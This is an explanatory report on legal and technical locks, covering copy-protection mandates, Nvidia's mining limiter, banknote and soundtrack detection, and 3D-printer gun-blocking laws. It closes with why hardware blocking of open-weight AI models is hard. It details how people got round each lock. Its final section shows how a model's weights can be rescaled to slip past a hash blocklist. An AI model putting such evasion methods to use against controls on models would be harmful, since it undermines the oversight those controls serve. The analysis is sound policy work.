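The U.S. Senate's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* (2002) would have given manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups a year to agree on a standard lock. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have written the standard. After that, nobody could have sold a "digital media device" without the lock or knowingly removed it from one. The bill allowed people to record television programmes for use at home, and it exempted devices that consumers had already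 bought.

The bill's definition of a digital media device included any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, which describes every PC and most programs. *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* (Seltzer, 2010) cites Edward Felten's list of other products the bill would have covered, including baby monitors and a talking toy fish.

Intel, other computer companies and the EFF opposed the bill. Leslie Vadasz of Intel told the committee that a government process would bring innovation to "a screeching halt" and that the media industry would turn the PC into "an expensive DVD player". He added that his industry was more than 20 times the size of the one it was being asked to protect.

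Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, also objected. In *Testimony of The Honorable Patrick Leahy*, Leahy (2002) said that the 1998 copyright law had deliberately left companies to choose their own locks, or to use none. He doubted that an agency would choose better or faster than they could. In *Two Views of Copyright Protection*, Long (2002) noted that the bill had no counterpart in the House of Representatives and that the Bush administration had concerns about it. The bill died when that Congress ended. Internet News' *Congress Adjourns Digital Copyright Fight Remains* reported that John McCain, who was about to replace Hollings as committee chairman, was said to oppose such a plan.

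The politics were bad for Hollings, but his bill also had a problem that better lobbying would not have solved. The 1992 Act had failed to control copying because it left out computers. Including them meant regulating almost everything the computer industry made, which gave the whole industry a reason to fight him.

### The broadcast flag

Film studios and broadcasters next asked for a rule limited to digital television. Cable and satellite companies could encrypt their programmes, but local stations broadcast without encryption so that anyone with a set could watch. The studios warned that they would move their most valuable programmes to pay television unless broadcasts had some protection too.

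The broadcast flag was a code in a digital television signal that marked a programme as not to be spread over the internet. A receiver that ignored the flag would still show the picture, so the system depended on a law that made manufacturers honour the flag. In November 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to honour it in any device made from July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including PCs with television tuners.

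*Copyright Protection of Digital Television* (Welborn, 2005) explains that the rule required the lock to resist only "an ordinary user using generally available tools or equipment", and that older digital sets would keep working without restrictions. Even this weak standard was awkward for open-source software, which users are free to change.

Libraries and consumer groups challenged the FCC's rule in court. A North Carolina librarian described helping a professor put short clips of a Spanish-language talk show online for a language course, which the flag would probably have prevented. In May 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court held that Congress had let the FCC regulate televisions while they receive a broadcast, but not what they do with the programme afterwards.

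The judges did not decide whether the flag was a good idea or whether it conflicted with copyright law. Congress could have revived the rule by giving the FCC the missing power, but it never did.

### Section 1201

Section 1201 of the law that Leahy defended, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), protects the locks that companies choose to use. It bans bypassing an access control, meaning a lock that prevents unauthorised access to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives the example of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device. Section 1201 also bans making or supplying tools designed mainly to bypass such locks. Someone who wilfully breaks these rules for profit can face up to five years in prison for a first offence.

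A person can break the DMCA's ban on circumventing locks without copying anything illegally. To protect lawful uses, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice. The EFF requested one for jailbreaking phones in the rulemaking that began in 2008. Cheng (2010), in *iPhone Jailbreaking Under the DMCA*, cites estimates that owners had jailbroken between 10 and 25 per cent of iPhones by then, but concludes that jailbreaking was illegal without an exemption. The Librarian granted the exemption in July 2010.

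The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* shows that owners may now also jailbreak tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers. For games consoles, the exemption covers only preserving old games. Exemptions expire unless the Librarian renews them. According to the *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office said in October 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing all current exemptions except the one for medical-device repair, which has opponents and needs a fuller review.

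Exemptions allow an owner to bypass a lock, but *Copyright Law of the United States* states that they are no defence for someone accused of supplying the tools. Most owners cannot find a flaw in an iPhone themselves, so they rely on people whose legal position is less certain than their own.

### Hotz and Bowser

In January 2011, days after George Hotz published a PlayStation 3 key, Sony sued him under section 1201 and a law against computer hacking. They settled within three months, but by then the key had spread across the internet. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing but accepted a permanent court order not to tamper with Sony's products.

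Gary Bowser worked for Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for running copied games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. American prosecutors charged him in 2020, and he pleaded guilty to offences under section 1201. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a civil one. The prosecution badly damaged Team Xecuter's business, but hobbyists later designed cheap replacements for its modchips.

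A business is easier to stop than an anonymous hacker because it has customers, bank accounts and often an office. Intel counted on this after the HDCP leak. Prosecutions can be more effective when very few people know how to break a lock, as the arrest of Voksi and the disbanding of DenuvOwO suggest.

The effect on lawful companies may have been larger. Seltzer compares compact discs, which had no encryption, with DVDs, which did. Diamond could build the Rio without asking the record companies, and hundreds of other portable players followed. The DMCA made it risky to decrypt DVDs without permission, so a company that wanted to do the same for DVDs needed a restrictive licence, as Blu-ray manufacturers later did. Film files were also much larger than music files, so the law doesn't explain the whole difference. But it gave studios some of the control over product design that Hollings had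 failed to win for them, without an agency having to write a standard.

### Doctorow's war on general-purpose computing

Cory Doctorow, who campaigned against the broadcast flag for the EFF, drew a broader argument from these disputes. He argued that if nobody can build a computer that refuses only unwanted programs, lawmakers have to rely on added restrictions that owners will try to remove. Lawmakers will then have to ban the tools for removing them, and later information about how to do it. He expected other industries and governments to follow copyright holders in making such demands as computers spread into more products. Some American states have since considered bills to make 3D printers refuse gun designs.

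The best reply to Doctorow is that a lock can be useful without being able to recognise bad programs. The iPhone and the Xbox One run only programs their makers have approved. Most owners accept this, and the Xbox One's lock lasted for the console's whole commercial life. Such a machine may be enough for a government that wants to stop most people from running bad programs most of the time. Doctorow thinks his side has mostly been losing.

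Each argument is right about a different kind of machine. The locks on phones and consoles work partly because people who want to run something else can use a PC. An approved list on every PC would also block programs that people write for themselves, unless each one were approved. To impose such a list, a government would need a mandate about as broad as the Hollings bill, and would still have to deal with the PCs people already own. Doctorow's argument therefore explains why locks are so hard to extend to every computer, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

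### Why open models need a different law

Section 1201 would be a poor basis for banning an AI model. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, it covers locks that control access to "a work protected under this title", meaning a copyrighted work. When a developer publishes a model's weights under a free licence, the copyright owner has already given people permission to run them, and the file usually has no lock to bypass.

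A chip maker might still use section 1201 to defend a lock in its hardware. The chip's built-in software is copyrighted, and the company could argue that anyone who disables the lock is bypassing protection for that software. Apple made much the same argument about the iPhone. Courts have been wary of such claims. In 2004, appeals courts ruled against a printer company and a garage-door opener company that had sued makers of compatible products under the DMCA. Cheng warns that the outcome can depend on arbitrary details of how a company designs its software.

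Even if the chip maker won, section 1201 would only forbid people from removing the lock. It would not require other manufacturers to fit one, or stop anyone from running the model on a computer without one. The Copyright Office has already declined to use its exemptions to settle a dispute about AI. It refused an exemption for research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). To keep people from running an open model, a government would need a new law, which could ban the model or require hardware that blocks it.

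## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021, the chip company Nvidia began selling graphics cards that slowed down mining for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that people could earn by running their cards day and night. The cards ran everything else at full speed. No law required this limit, which is the closest precedent for stopping consumer graphics cards from running certain AI models.

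A graphics card does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits games, mining and AI. During the shortage of 2020 and 2021, miners used automated programs to buy up cards from online shops. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the RTX 3060, on sale from 25 February, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Miners could instead buy the CMP, a separate line of cards with no socket for a screen.

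From late May, Nvidia also limited mining on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the boxes would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR), and that cards people already owned would keep their full speed.

### How the limiter recognised mining

Ethereum miners competed to guess a number. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, describes how a card tested each guess:

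1. The card combined the guess with data from the new block of transactions and scrambled them into a 128-byte value.
2. This value pointed to a place in a dataset of about four gigabytes, which the card kept in its own memory.
3. The card read the data there and mixed it into the value, which then pointed to a new place.
4. After 64 rounds of this, the card condensed the value to 32 bytes. If the result was low enough, the guess won. If not, the card tried another.

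A card's hash rate is the number of guesses it tests per second, usually given in millions (MH/s).

Ethereum mining spends most of its time reading memory, so a faster processor helps little. The memory reads also make mining easy to recognise, because for hours the card reads small pieces of data from scattered places in one very large dataset. Wuebbling wrote that Nvidia's driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining. Nvidia did not say which attributes, but the pattern of memory reads is the obvious candidate.

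Miners could not avoid detection by changing the calculation, because other computers on the network checked each winning guess and would have rejected it. (Someone running an AI model has more freedom, since a slightly different calculation can give an equally useful answer.)

Miners could try to change the driver, so Nvidia tied it to the card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) quotes company spokesman Brian Del Rizzo describing "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware). According to HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction*, the firmware accepted only drivers with the right cryptographic signature. Nvidia also encrypted the firmware so that they could not simply edit it.

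### How miners got the speed back

Nvidia itself broke the limit within a month, when it released a test driver for software developers in mid-March that still contained code for switching the limiter off. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* asked how a driver alone could do this if the handshake worked as Del Rizzo had described. The handshake probably checked whether the driver came from Nvidia, and this one did. The leaked policy file that unlocked Windows RT tablets also had a genuine signature.

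With this driver, an RTX 3060 mined at its full rate of about 50 MH/s. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* noted that each card needed a screen or a dummy plug and had to sit directly in the motherboard, which ruled out the extension cables that large mining rigs use. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies stayed online. A later driver restored the limit only for people who installed it. The *LHR guide* for T-Rex, a popular mining program, advised owners of the first RTX 3060s to keep the withdrawn driver.

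The next break came in August, less than three months after the LHR cards went on sale. A mining program called NBMiner mined just slowly enough to avoid setting off the limiter, without changing the driver or firmware. In the release notes, *NBMiner v39.0*, NebuTech recommended aiming for 68 per cent of full speed and warned that a higher setting was more likely to trigger the limiter, which would make the card much slower. UNIKO's Hardware reported a test in which an RTX 3080 Ti worked well at 69 per cent, but the driver slowed it down at 70.

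The limiter evidently responded to how hard the card was mining, and it stopped restricting the card after a short pause. Whenever T-Rex's program tripped the limiter, it paused for 20 seconds, then tried again at a lower setting. The program could detect each trip from the sudden drop in speed, so it could find the threshold by trial and error.

In October 2021, the T-Rex mining program added a way to use the remaining capacity. A card could mine Ethereum at about 30 per cent of its full rate and use the other 70 per cent to mine a second currency, such as Ravencoin. HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter* explained that the card had to hold both currencies' datasets, which took at least 8 or 10 gigabytes of memory, depending on the operating system.

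Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, still maintained that nobody would be able to unlock the cards completely, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*.

In early 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole what it said was a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including designs, drivers and firmware. The group demanded that Nvidia remove the limit from all its 30-series cards, as HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* reported. It also offered to sell a bypass for $1 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* pointed out that a buyer would have little time to earn the money back, because Ethereum planned to end mining that year. Police apparently arrested members of the group before it published a working bypass. Another supposed unlocking tool from this period turned out to be malware.

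NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, released the full unlock in May 2022. Tom's Hardware tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti in *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, and PC Gamer reported another test of the same model in *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The figures below come from several testers with different settings, so small differences mean little.

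| Date | What the miner was using | RTX 3080 Ti hash rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before August 2021 | Ordinary mining software, with the limit working | 55 MH/s |
| August 2021 | NBMiner's partial unlock | 72 MH/s |
| Just before NiceHash's release | Earlier software | 77–88 MH/s |
| May 2022 | NiceHash's full unlock | 108–117 MH/s |
| October 2022 | Nvidia's own driver, without the limit | 112–113 MH/s |

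NiceHash's first release did not work on two newer cards, the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware found that the RTX 3080 still mined at only about 65 MH/s. Soon afterwards, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) reported that NiceHash had brought both cards to 90 per cent of full speed, or about 104 MH/s for the RTX 3080.

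In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no miners, a change known as the Merge. The following month, Nvidia dropped the limiter from its Windows and Linux drivers. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reported that the release notes did not mention the removal and that a user discovered it by running a mining program.

### Did it help gamers?

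Kress said the limited cards were Nvidia's most effective way of easing the shortage. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) argued that the limiter had failed, and that prices fell only because cryptocurrencies crashed and the Merge ended mining.

TechPowerUp is probably closer to the truth. In October 2021, eight months after the first limited card, HotHardware wrote that it might be another year before shops routinely had cards in stock. Miners could also buy cards without a limit, including the RTX 3090, older models and cards from Nvidia's rival AMD. By the time NiceHash released its full unlock, cards were already getting cheaper and easier to find.

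The limiter also deterred miners less when the price of Ethereum's currency, ether, was high, which was when they had most reason to buy cards. In May 2022 an unlocked RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day and needed almost a year to pay for itself. At half speed it would have needed about two years, and mining was due to end well before then. But Cibean noted in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* that ether had lost half its value since its peak. At the peak, other things being equal, a card at half speed would have earned as much as an unlocked one did in May 2022.

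Still, the limiter kept many cards at half speed for almost three months and well below full speed on Ethereum for most of another year. Some miners must have decided against buying these cards, though it is hard to say how many.

A limiter that detects a pattern can also slow down the wrong program. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) described Nvidia's limiter as acting on "workloads resembling mining", and it affected more than Ethereum. The user who discovered that the limiter had been removed found that Autolykos, another currency's mining algorithm, now ran at full speed too. Gamers seem to have had little trouble. One TechPowerUp reader thought any loss of speed from the driver's monitoring would be too small to measure. Mining is unusually easy to single out because few other programs repeat the same calculation for days.

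### Nvidia's mixed motives

Nvidia wanted to keep gamers happy but also to sell cards to miners. Its mining cards compared poorly with its gaming cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* listed the fastest CMP model announced at launch, the 90HX, at 86 MH/s and 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 without the mining limit reached 98 MH/s at 224 watts. AnandTech estimated that the 90HX would make sense at about $600. According to Xing, it sold for roughly $1,400 to $1,700 in 2021. At that price, miners had little reason to buy one unless Nvidia made its gaming cards worse at mining.

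CMP sales brought in $550 million over Nvidia's 2022 financial year, though only $24 million of that came in the last quarter. The mining cards also helped Nvidia because few gamers would want a used card that cannot drive a screen, whereas the used gaming cards that miners sold off cheaply when mining ended competed with Nvidia's new ones.

By October 2022 Nvidia had too many unsold cards, and TechPowerUp called the removal of the limiter "a last-ditch effort to clear inventory". Nvidia's concern for gamers may have been sincere, but the company also profited from the mining it was restricting, and it had no reason to keep defending the limiter once the restriction stopped helping its sales.

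### Software limits and missing parts

Nvidia also limited its mining cards so that they would be bad at everything except mining. One of them, the CMP 170HX, has the same basic design as the A100, a data-centre chip widely used for AI. On the CMP 170HX, Nvidia slowed the instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which AI programs use constantly, to about 1/32 of its normal speed.

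Xing tested a workaround from the open-source community, recompiling programs so that they multiply and add in separate steps. This takes two instructions instead of one, so the card can reach at most half its normal speed, or 16 times the slowed speed. Xing measured a speedup of more than 15 times in basic arithmetic and over three times in some language-model tests. Even with recompiled programs, the card is still limited by its 8 gigabytes of memory and its slow connection to the rest of the PC.

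Nvidia's drivers have also restricted how people could use gaming cards in virtual machines, how many videos the cards could encode at once and whether two cards could exchange data directly. Users got around these limits by patching the drivers or feeding them false information. This worked because the chips could already do all these things and only the drivers prevented it.

Firmware is harder to change because Nvidia signs it. TechPowerUp reported on hobbyists' tools that could bypass the signature check, but only on cards up to the RTX 20 series, the generation before the mining limiter. On cards as recent as the RTX 4090, the tools could still load official firmware made for a different card. Overclock3D's *RTX 5090 full potential unlocked with ROG Matrix BIOS* describes owners who raised their cards' power limits by loading firmware that Asus had written for its own 800-watt model,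 though this did not work on every RTX 5090. A signature shows who made the firmware, so the card needs a separate check that the firmware is meant for its model.

### Slower cards for China

Since October 2023, American export rules have kept Nvidia from selling its fastest gaming cards in China. The rules score each chip's processing power and set a limit of 4,800, which the RTX 4090 exceeded by about 10 per cent. Nvidia has tried three ways to make a compliant card.

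The first, the RTX 4090D, had about 11 per cent fewer processing cores. TechPowerUp reported that it was about 5 or 6 per cent slower in games and 10 per cent slower in one image-generation test. Owners could not restore the missing cores, but they could run the remaining ones faster. In a test by the Hong Kong site HKEPC, which TechPowerUp also covered, a heavily overclocked RTX 4090D matched a standard RTX 4090. (An RTX 4090 can be overclocked too, so this did not erase the difference between them.)

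For the RTX 5090D, announced in January 2025, Nvidia kept every core and cut only the AI speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports a 29 per cent drop, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second, which gave the card a score of 4,750, just under the limit. Nvidia did not explain how it did this. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a claim by one user of a Chinese forum that the card locks itself three seconds after detecting mining or AI inference (running a trained model). The user apparently said that generative AI was exempt, which is odd because generating text or images is also inference. The claim is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia has built a working detector for AI.

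The third card appeared in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* (2025) reported that it kept the lower AI speed and had 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Nvidia disabled four of the chip's 16 memory channels and left the four matching spaces on the circuit board empty.

In May 2026, Chinese customs stopped approving imports of this card without giving a reason. *Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026) still described the card's AI speed as locked in firmware, more than a year after Nvidia introduced that limit. It also mentioned illegal sales of the full RTX 5090 in China at ¥91,999, more than five times the launch price of the RTX 5090D. Some buyers apparently preferred to pay that much for an unrestricted card.

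Missing cores and memory held up best as limits because no download can replace them. The RTX 5090D's firmware limit may also have held, but how it works is still unclear. Missing parts make a card worse at everything, though, and the RTX 5090D V2's smaller memory can slow games as well as AI. To slow mining without slowing games, Nvidia needed software that could distinguish between them, and miners learned to stay just below its threshold.

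## Machines that refuse public files: banknotes, watermarked sound and gun designs

Nvidia's limiter detected a kind of calculation, while colour copiers and Blu-ray players detect particular content. Two American states have passed laws that may make 3D printers do the same. Encryption can't protect this material, because anyone can scan a banknote or download an unencrypted copy of a film or gun design, so the machine has to recognise the item and refuse it.

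### Banknotes

Banknote designers once relied on fine patterns that came out visibly wrong on a low-resolution copy. Steven Murdoch (2006), a security researcher at Cambridge, explained in *Software detection of banknote images* that better copiers defeated this protection. Many central banks then added a pattern of small circles, known as the EURion constellation, to their notes, and makers of colour photocopiers built machines that will not copy anything containing it.

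Cheap scanners and inkjet printers let people forge notes at home. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) reports that the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, responded in May 2000 by authorising work on a system for personal computers. This became the Counterfeit Deterrence System, announced in March 2004. According to Currency News, it relies on a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc, which central banks embed in the artwork of their notes. When a scanner, printer or image editor detects a protected note, it stops and refers the user to the rules on reproducing currency.

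Manufacturers installed the system at the central banks' request. The banks offered them finished detection code and promised that it would not track users or noticeably affect a product's performance. People with a lawful need for a picture of a banknote could get one from the central bank. Manufacturers had little to lose, since few customers would openly complain about being unable to copy money. They may also have wanted to avoid stricter measures. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by the central banks' working group on counterfeiting (CBCDG), mentions that some countries are considering legislation and import restrictions.

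Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, tested altered images of banknotes and found that the EURion circles alone determined whether a photocopier would copy an image. The circles seemed to make no difference to Photoshop or its rival Paint Shop Pro, although people had assumed that Photoshop was using them when it began refusing banknotes. One picture of a £10 note with all the known circles opened normally, but the programs rejected a version that was one column of pixels wider, even with the circles blanked out.

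Murdoch also found that the programs could recognise a £20 note from a piece 319 pixels square, about 1.5 per cent of the scanned image. They did not recognise a note that had been stretched, rotated or compressed enough. Most pictures either opened or produced an error quickly, but borderline ones took a few seconds longer. He inferred that the software runs a series of tests, each slower and more accurate than the last, and stops once the result is clear.

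He never got the software to reject an innocent image. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, said it had turned down earlier versions because they rejected too many innocent images. The detector therefore seems to let doubtful images through, which makes it easier to evade but spares honest customers. It also misses notes that lack the watermark. A Photoshop user told The E-Sylum, a newsletter for collectors, that the program detected the new American $20 note but not the old one, or any $1, $10, $50 or $100 note.

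The check was also easy to switch off. Consult Hyperion's *Defending cash* (2008) reports that it took two minutes to find a download that disabled the check in Photoshop.

Even so, the system may stop many casual forgers. Someone who tries to copy a £20 note on impulse may give up at Photoshop's error message. A forger who downloads a way to disable that check may face another in the scanner or printer. Anyone who gets past them all still has only a picture of a note, on the wrong paper and without a working hologram, and has to persuade a shopkeeper to accept it. The central banks call the system one layer of protection among several. Digimarc (2022) announced that the banks had extended its contract to the end of 2029, so they evidently still find the system useful, though the extension doesn't show how many forgeries it prevents.

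### Cinavia

A decrypted film normally plays on any device. The American company Verance developed Cinavia, a watermark for film soundtracks, to change that. The AACS licence has required new Blu-ray players to detect the watermark since 2012.

The studio mixes a faint code into the soundtrack, which listeners are not supposed to notice. The code survives compression and conversion to other formats, and can even survive a microphone recording made in a cinema. It tells the player where the soundtrack should have come from:

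- One code marks sound made for cinemas. If a home player detects it, someone has probably copied the film before its release on disc, and the player stops.
- Another marks sound from a commercial disc. The player allows it if the disc has AACS encryption, but mutes the sound if it comes from an ordinary file or a home-made disc.

The player needs time to detect the code, so a copied film may run normally for several minutes before the sound disappears.

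Removing the encryption from a film therefore isn't enough to make it play on a licensed machine. Manufacturers could also add the detector to some devices they had already sold. Sony did this by updating the PlayStation 3, which many people used to watch downloaded films.

Cinavia works only in players that check for it. VLC, a free media player, has no detector and plays the watermark as part of the sound. Many phones and inexpensive media boxes do the same. The AACS licence doesn't bind their makers, because playing an unencrypted file doesn't require a key. Companies that sell copying software later offered tools to remove the watermark, but most people could avoid it by connecting a laptop to the television.

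Cinavia probably stopped some people from burning copies for a friend's Blu-ray player. It probably had little effect on downloads, because people who watch films on a computer may never have encountered it.

### Gun designs

Anyone can download files for printing guns and gun parts. Serial numbers help police trace guns, but home-made guns usually have none. Lieb (2026) reported in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that American police recovered nearly 27,500 privately made guns and submitted them to federal authorities in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. The figures don't show how many came from 3D printers.

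Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group behind California's bill, says recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026) notes that recoveries of all untraceable guns in the state fell by 23 per cent between 2021 and 2023. Both could be true if people switched to printers after California restricted gun-making kits in 2022.

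New York acted first, when its governor signed a budget bill on 27 May 2026 that bans the sale or delivery of 3D printers without blocking technology. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives an expert group a year to recommend standards and a state agency nine more months to turn them into rules. The definition of a printer also covers computer-controlled machines that cut parts out of solid material. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the ban takes effect a year after the state issues the rules, or in about 2029. Licensed gunsmiths can apply for permission to buy an unrestricted machine. If the experts decide that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the experts decide that it is.

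California's AB 2047 became law on 26 September 2026, but its sales ban may never take effect. The final text, given in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state to wait for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard for blocking technology. If the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the state has two years to write its own requirements, and the ban starts a year later. If ASTM has published no standard by July 2029, the state can stop checking for one.

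The version of the bill that legislators considered in June 2026 was much tougher. It would have banned unapproved printers from December 2029, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology to make guns. Legislators removed all of this in August. Fabbaloo, a 3D-printing news site that opposed the bill, pointed out in *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) that legislators had also removed the exemption for industrial printers. The site suspected that they wanted to vote for the bill and leave ASTM to kill it.

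According to the site, an ASTM standard is very unlikely. But the committee's staff had been told to expect one by mid-2028. If ASTM meets that date and the state uses all the time it is allowed, California's ban will begin in about 2031.

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have required blocking that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat, a standard that few of the locks on consoles and phones would have met. According to BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026), the requirement would have started in July 2027, but the bill died on 12 March 2026. Twelve days later, the governor signed a separate law, HB 2320, on the use of 3D printers and design files to make guns.

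### How a printer might recognise a gun

Before a 3D printer makes an object, a program called a slicer divides the design into thin layers and converts them into instructions for moving the print head. The printer normally receives these instructions rather than a picture of the finished object, and its firmware carries them out.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) describes two ways to check for gun designs under the June version of the bill. The printer's firmware could examine the instructions before printing, or the printer could accept instructions only from an approved slicer that had already examined the design. Either way, the software would need a library of known gun files and would have to recognise altered versions of them. New York has authorised a state library that can include scans of seized guns.

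One way to recognise altered versions is to compare shapes and dimensions instead of whole files. Physna, a company that develops this technology, told Lieb that it was "ready to be applied to this problem". Everytown also says the technology exists. But the Public Safety Committee's staff found no existing performance standards for it. Also, a company that searches for similar engineering parts doesn't usually have to deal with people trying to disguise them.

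### Objections and replies

Opponents argue that altering a design enough to avoid detection would take little skill, and that people could also split it into pieces or print a harmless shape and finish it by hand. Altered designs are easy to share, so this could become another case of "break once, run everywhere". A stricter detector would catch more of these designs but also block more innocent ones. Rory Mir of the EFF told Lieb that some pipes look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

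The June version of California's bill partly accounted for this. It required regular updates to the list of banned designs and limits on both kinds of error, but it barred the standards from demanding perfect detection. That is reasonable for a law meant to reduce the number of printed guns, though it doesn't answer the objection that a single successful design could spread to everyone who wants it.

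Open-source software is a second difficulty, because owners can change it. If the check is in the slicer, the printer must reject every other slicer, including free ones many hobbyists use. If it is in the firmware, the printer must reject modified firmware. Either way, the manufacturer must add something like secure boot to a machine that may cost only a few hundred dollars. The June bill allowed a "handshake" between the printer and outside software, provided it was just as hard to defeat.

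A coalition of technology and civil rights groups argued that printers lack the computing power to run the comparison themselves and would have to send every design to the manufacturer's servers. That would expose designs for unreleased products and medical devices as well as guns. The servers would be harder to tamper with than the printer, but the printer would still have to refuse any job the servers had not approved.

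The laws also let people keep the printers they already own. The head of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that there are more than three million printers worldwide, and people can build one from common parts. In *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), Moms Demand Action, a group allied with Everytown, describes the focus on future sales as a way to avoid disrupting legitimate users. New printers will replace old ones over time, and in *Stop New York's Attack on 3D Printing* (2026), the EFF warns that manufacturers will probably sell the New York version everywhere.

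Everytown mainly argues that bans on making guns work only after the fact, whereas a printer could stop a teenager from making one. It cites several cases of young people printing guns at home, including a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished weapons. Blocking could stop a beginner who downloads a well-known file and buys an ordinary printer, but someone making dozens of guns has a good reason to find an altered design or an older machine. The head of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that "it's not going to work", although the association supports the laws.

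### Comparing the three

| | Banknotes | Film soundtracks | Gun parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How stable is the forbidden item? | Official designs, which the issuer can mark | Fixed recordings, which the studio can mark | Designs that anyone can change, with no mark |
| Who has to cooperate? | The main makers of copiers, scanners, printers and image editors | Makers of licensed Blu-ray players | Every printer maker that sells in the state, and perhaps the makers of slicers |
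| How cheaply can a user avoid the check? | Another image editor may be free, but the printer may have its own check | Usually free, with a different player | An old or home-built printer, for perhaps a few hundred dollars |

Of the three, banknotes are the easiest for a machine to recognise because a forger has to reproduce someone else's design. A note that looks different is worthless, just as a miner who changed Ethereum's calculation earned nothing. A pirate has a little more freedom to alter a soundtrack, as long as it still sounds right. A gun part only has to work, and its designer has no reason to include a watermark for printers to find.

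Cinavia was ineffective even though its detector could identify a copied soundtrack reliably enough and manufacturers had signed contracts to include it, because viewers could switch to a free player that didn't check for the watermark. Avoiding a 3D printer's check would cost more, at least for someone who doesn't already own a printer. The states could therefore deter some beginners even with an imperfect detector, as long as most new printers have one.

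## Why blocking public model weights differs from protecting encrypted content

The video on a Blu-ray disc is encrypted and can't be played without a key, so AACS, the disc's copy protection system, only has to control who gets one. The publisher of an open-weight model has already released the weights unencrypted, and free programs will run them, so there is no key to withhold. Blocking the model on someone's graphics card would require the card to recognise it among everything else the owner might run and refuse to run it.

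A detector can mistakenly let the forbidden model through or refuse something harmless. Because it runs on the owner's computer, the owner can keep trying altered versions of the model until one passes, much as mining programs found the threshold of Nvidia's limiter by trial and error. Unlike a miner or a forger, someone running a model needs only useful answers, so they can change the file in many ways.

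### Changing the file but not the answers

The simplest blocklist would contain a cryptographic fingerprint of each banned file, made with the same kind of hash function that a TPM uses to record a PC's start-up. Changing a single bit of the file changes its fingerprint. Careless changes to most programs cause errors, but anyone can alter a model's weights without changing any of its answers.

A neural network consists of many small units. One common type, the ReLU, multiplies its input by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the unit's output by a second weight. Suppose the two weights are 3 and 4, and someone doubles the first and halves the second:

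| Input | Original weights, 3 and 4 | Altered weights, 6 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 × 3 = 15, then 15 × 4 = 60 | 5 × 6 = 30, then 30 × 2 = 60 |
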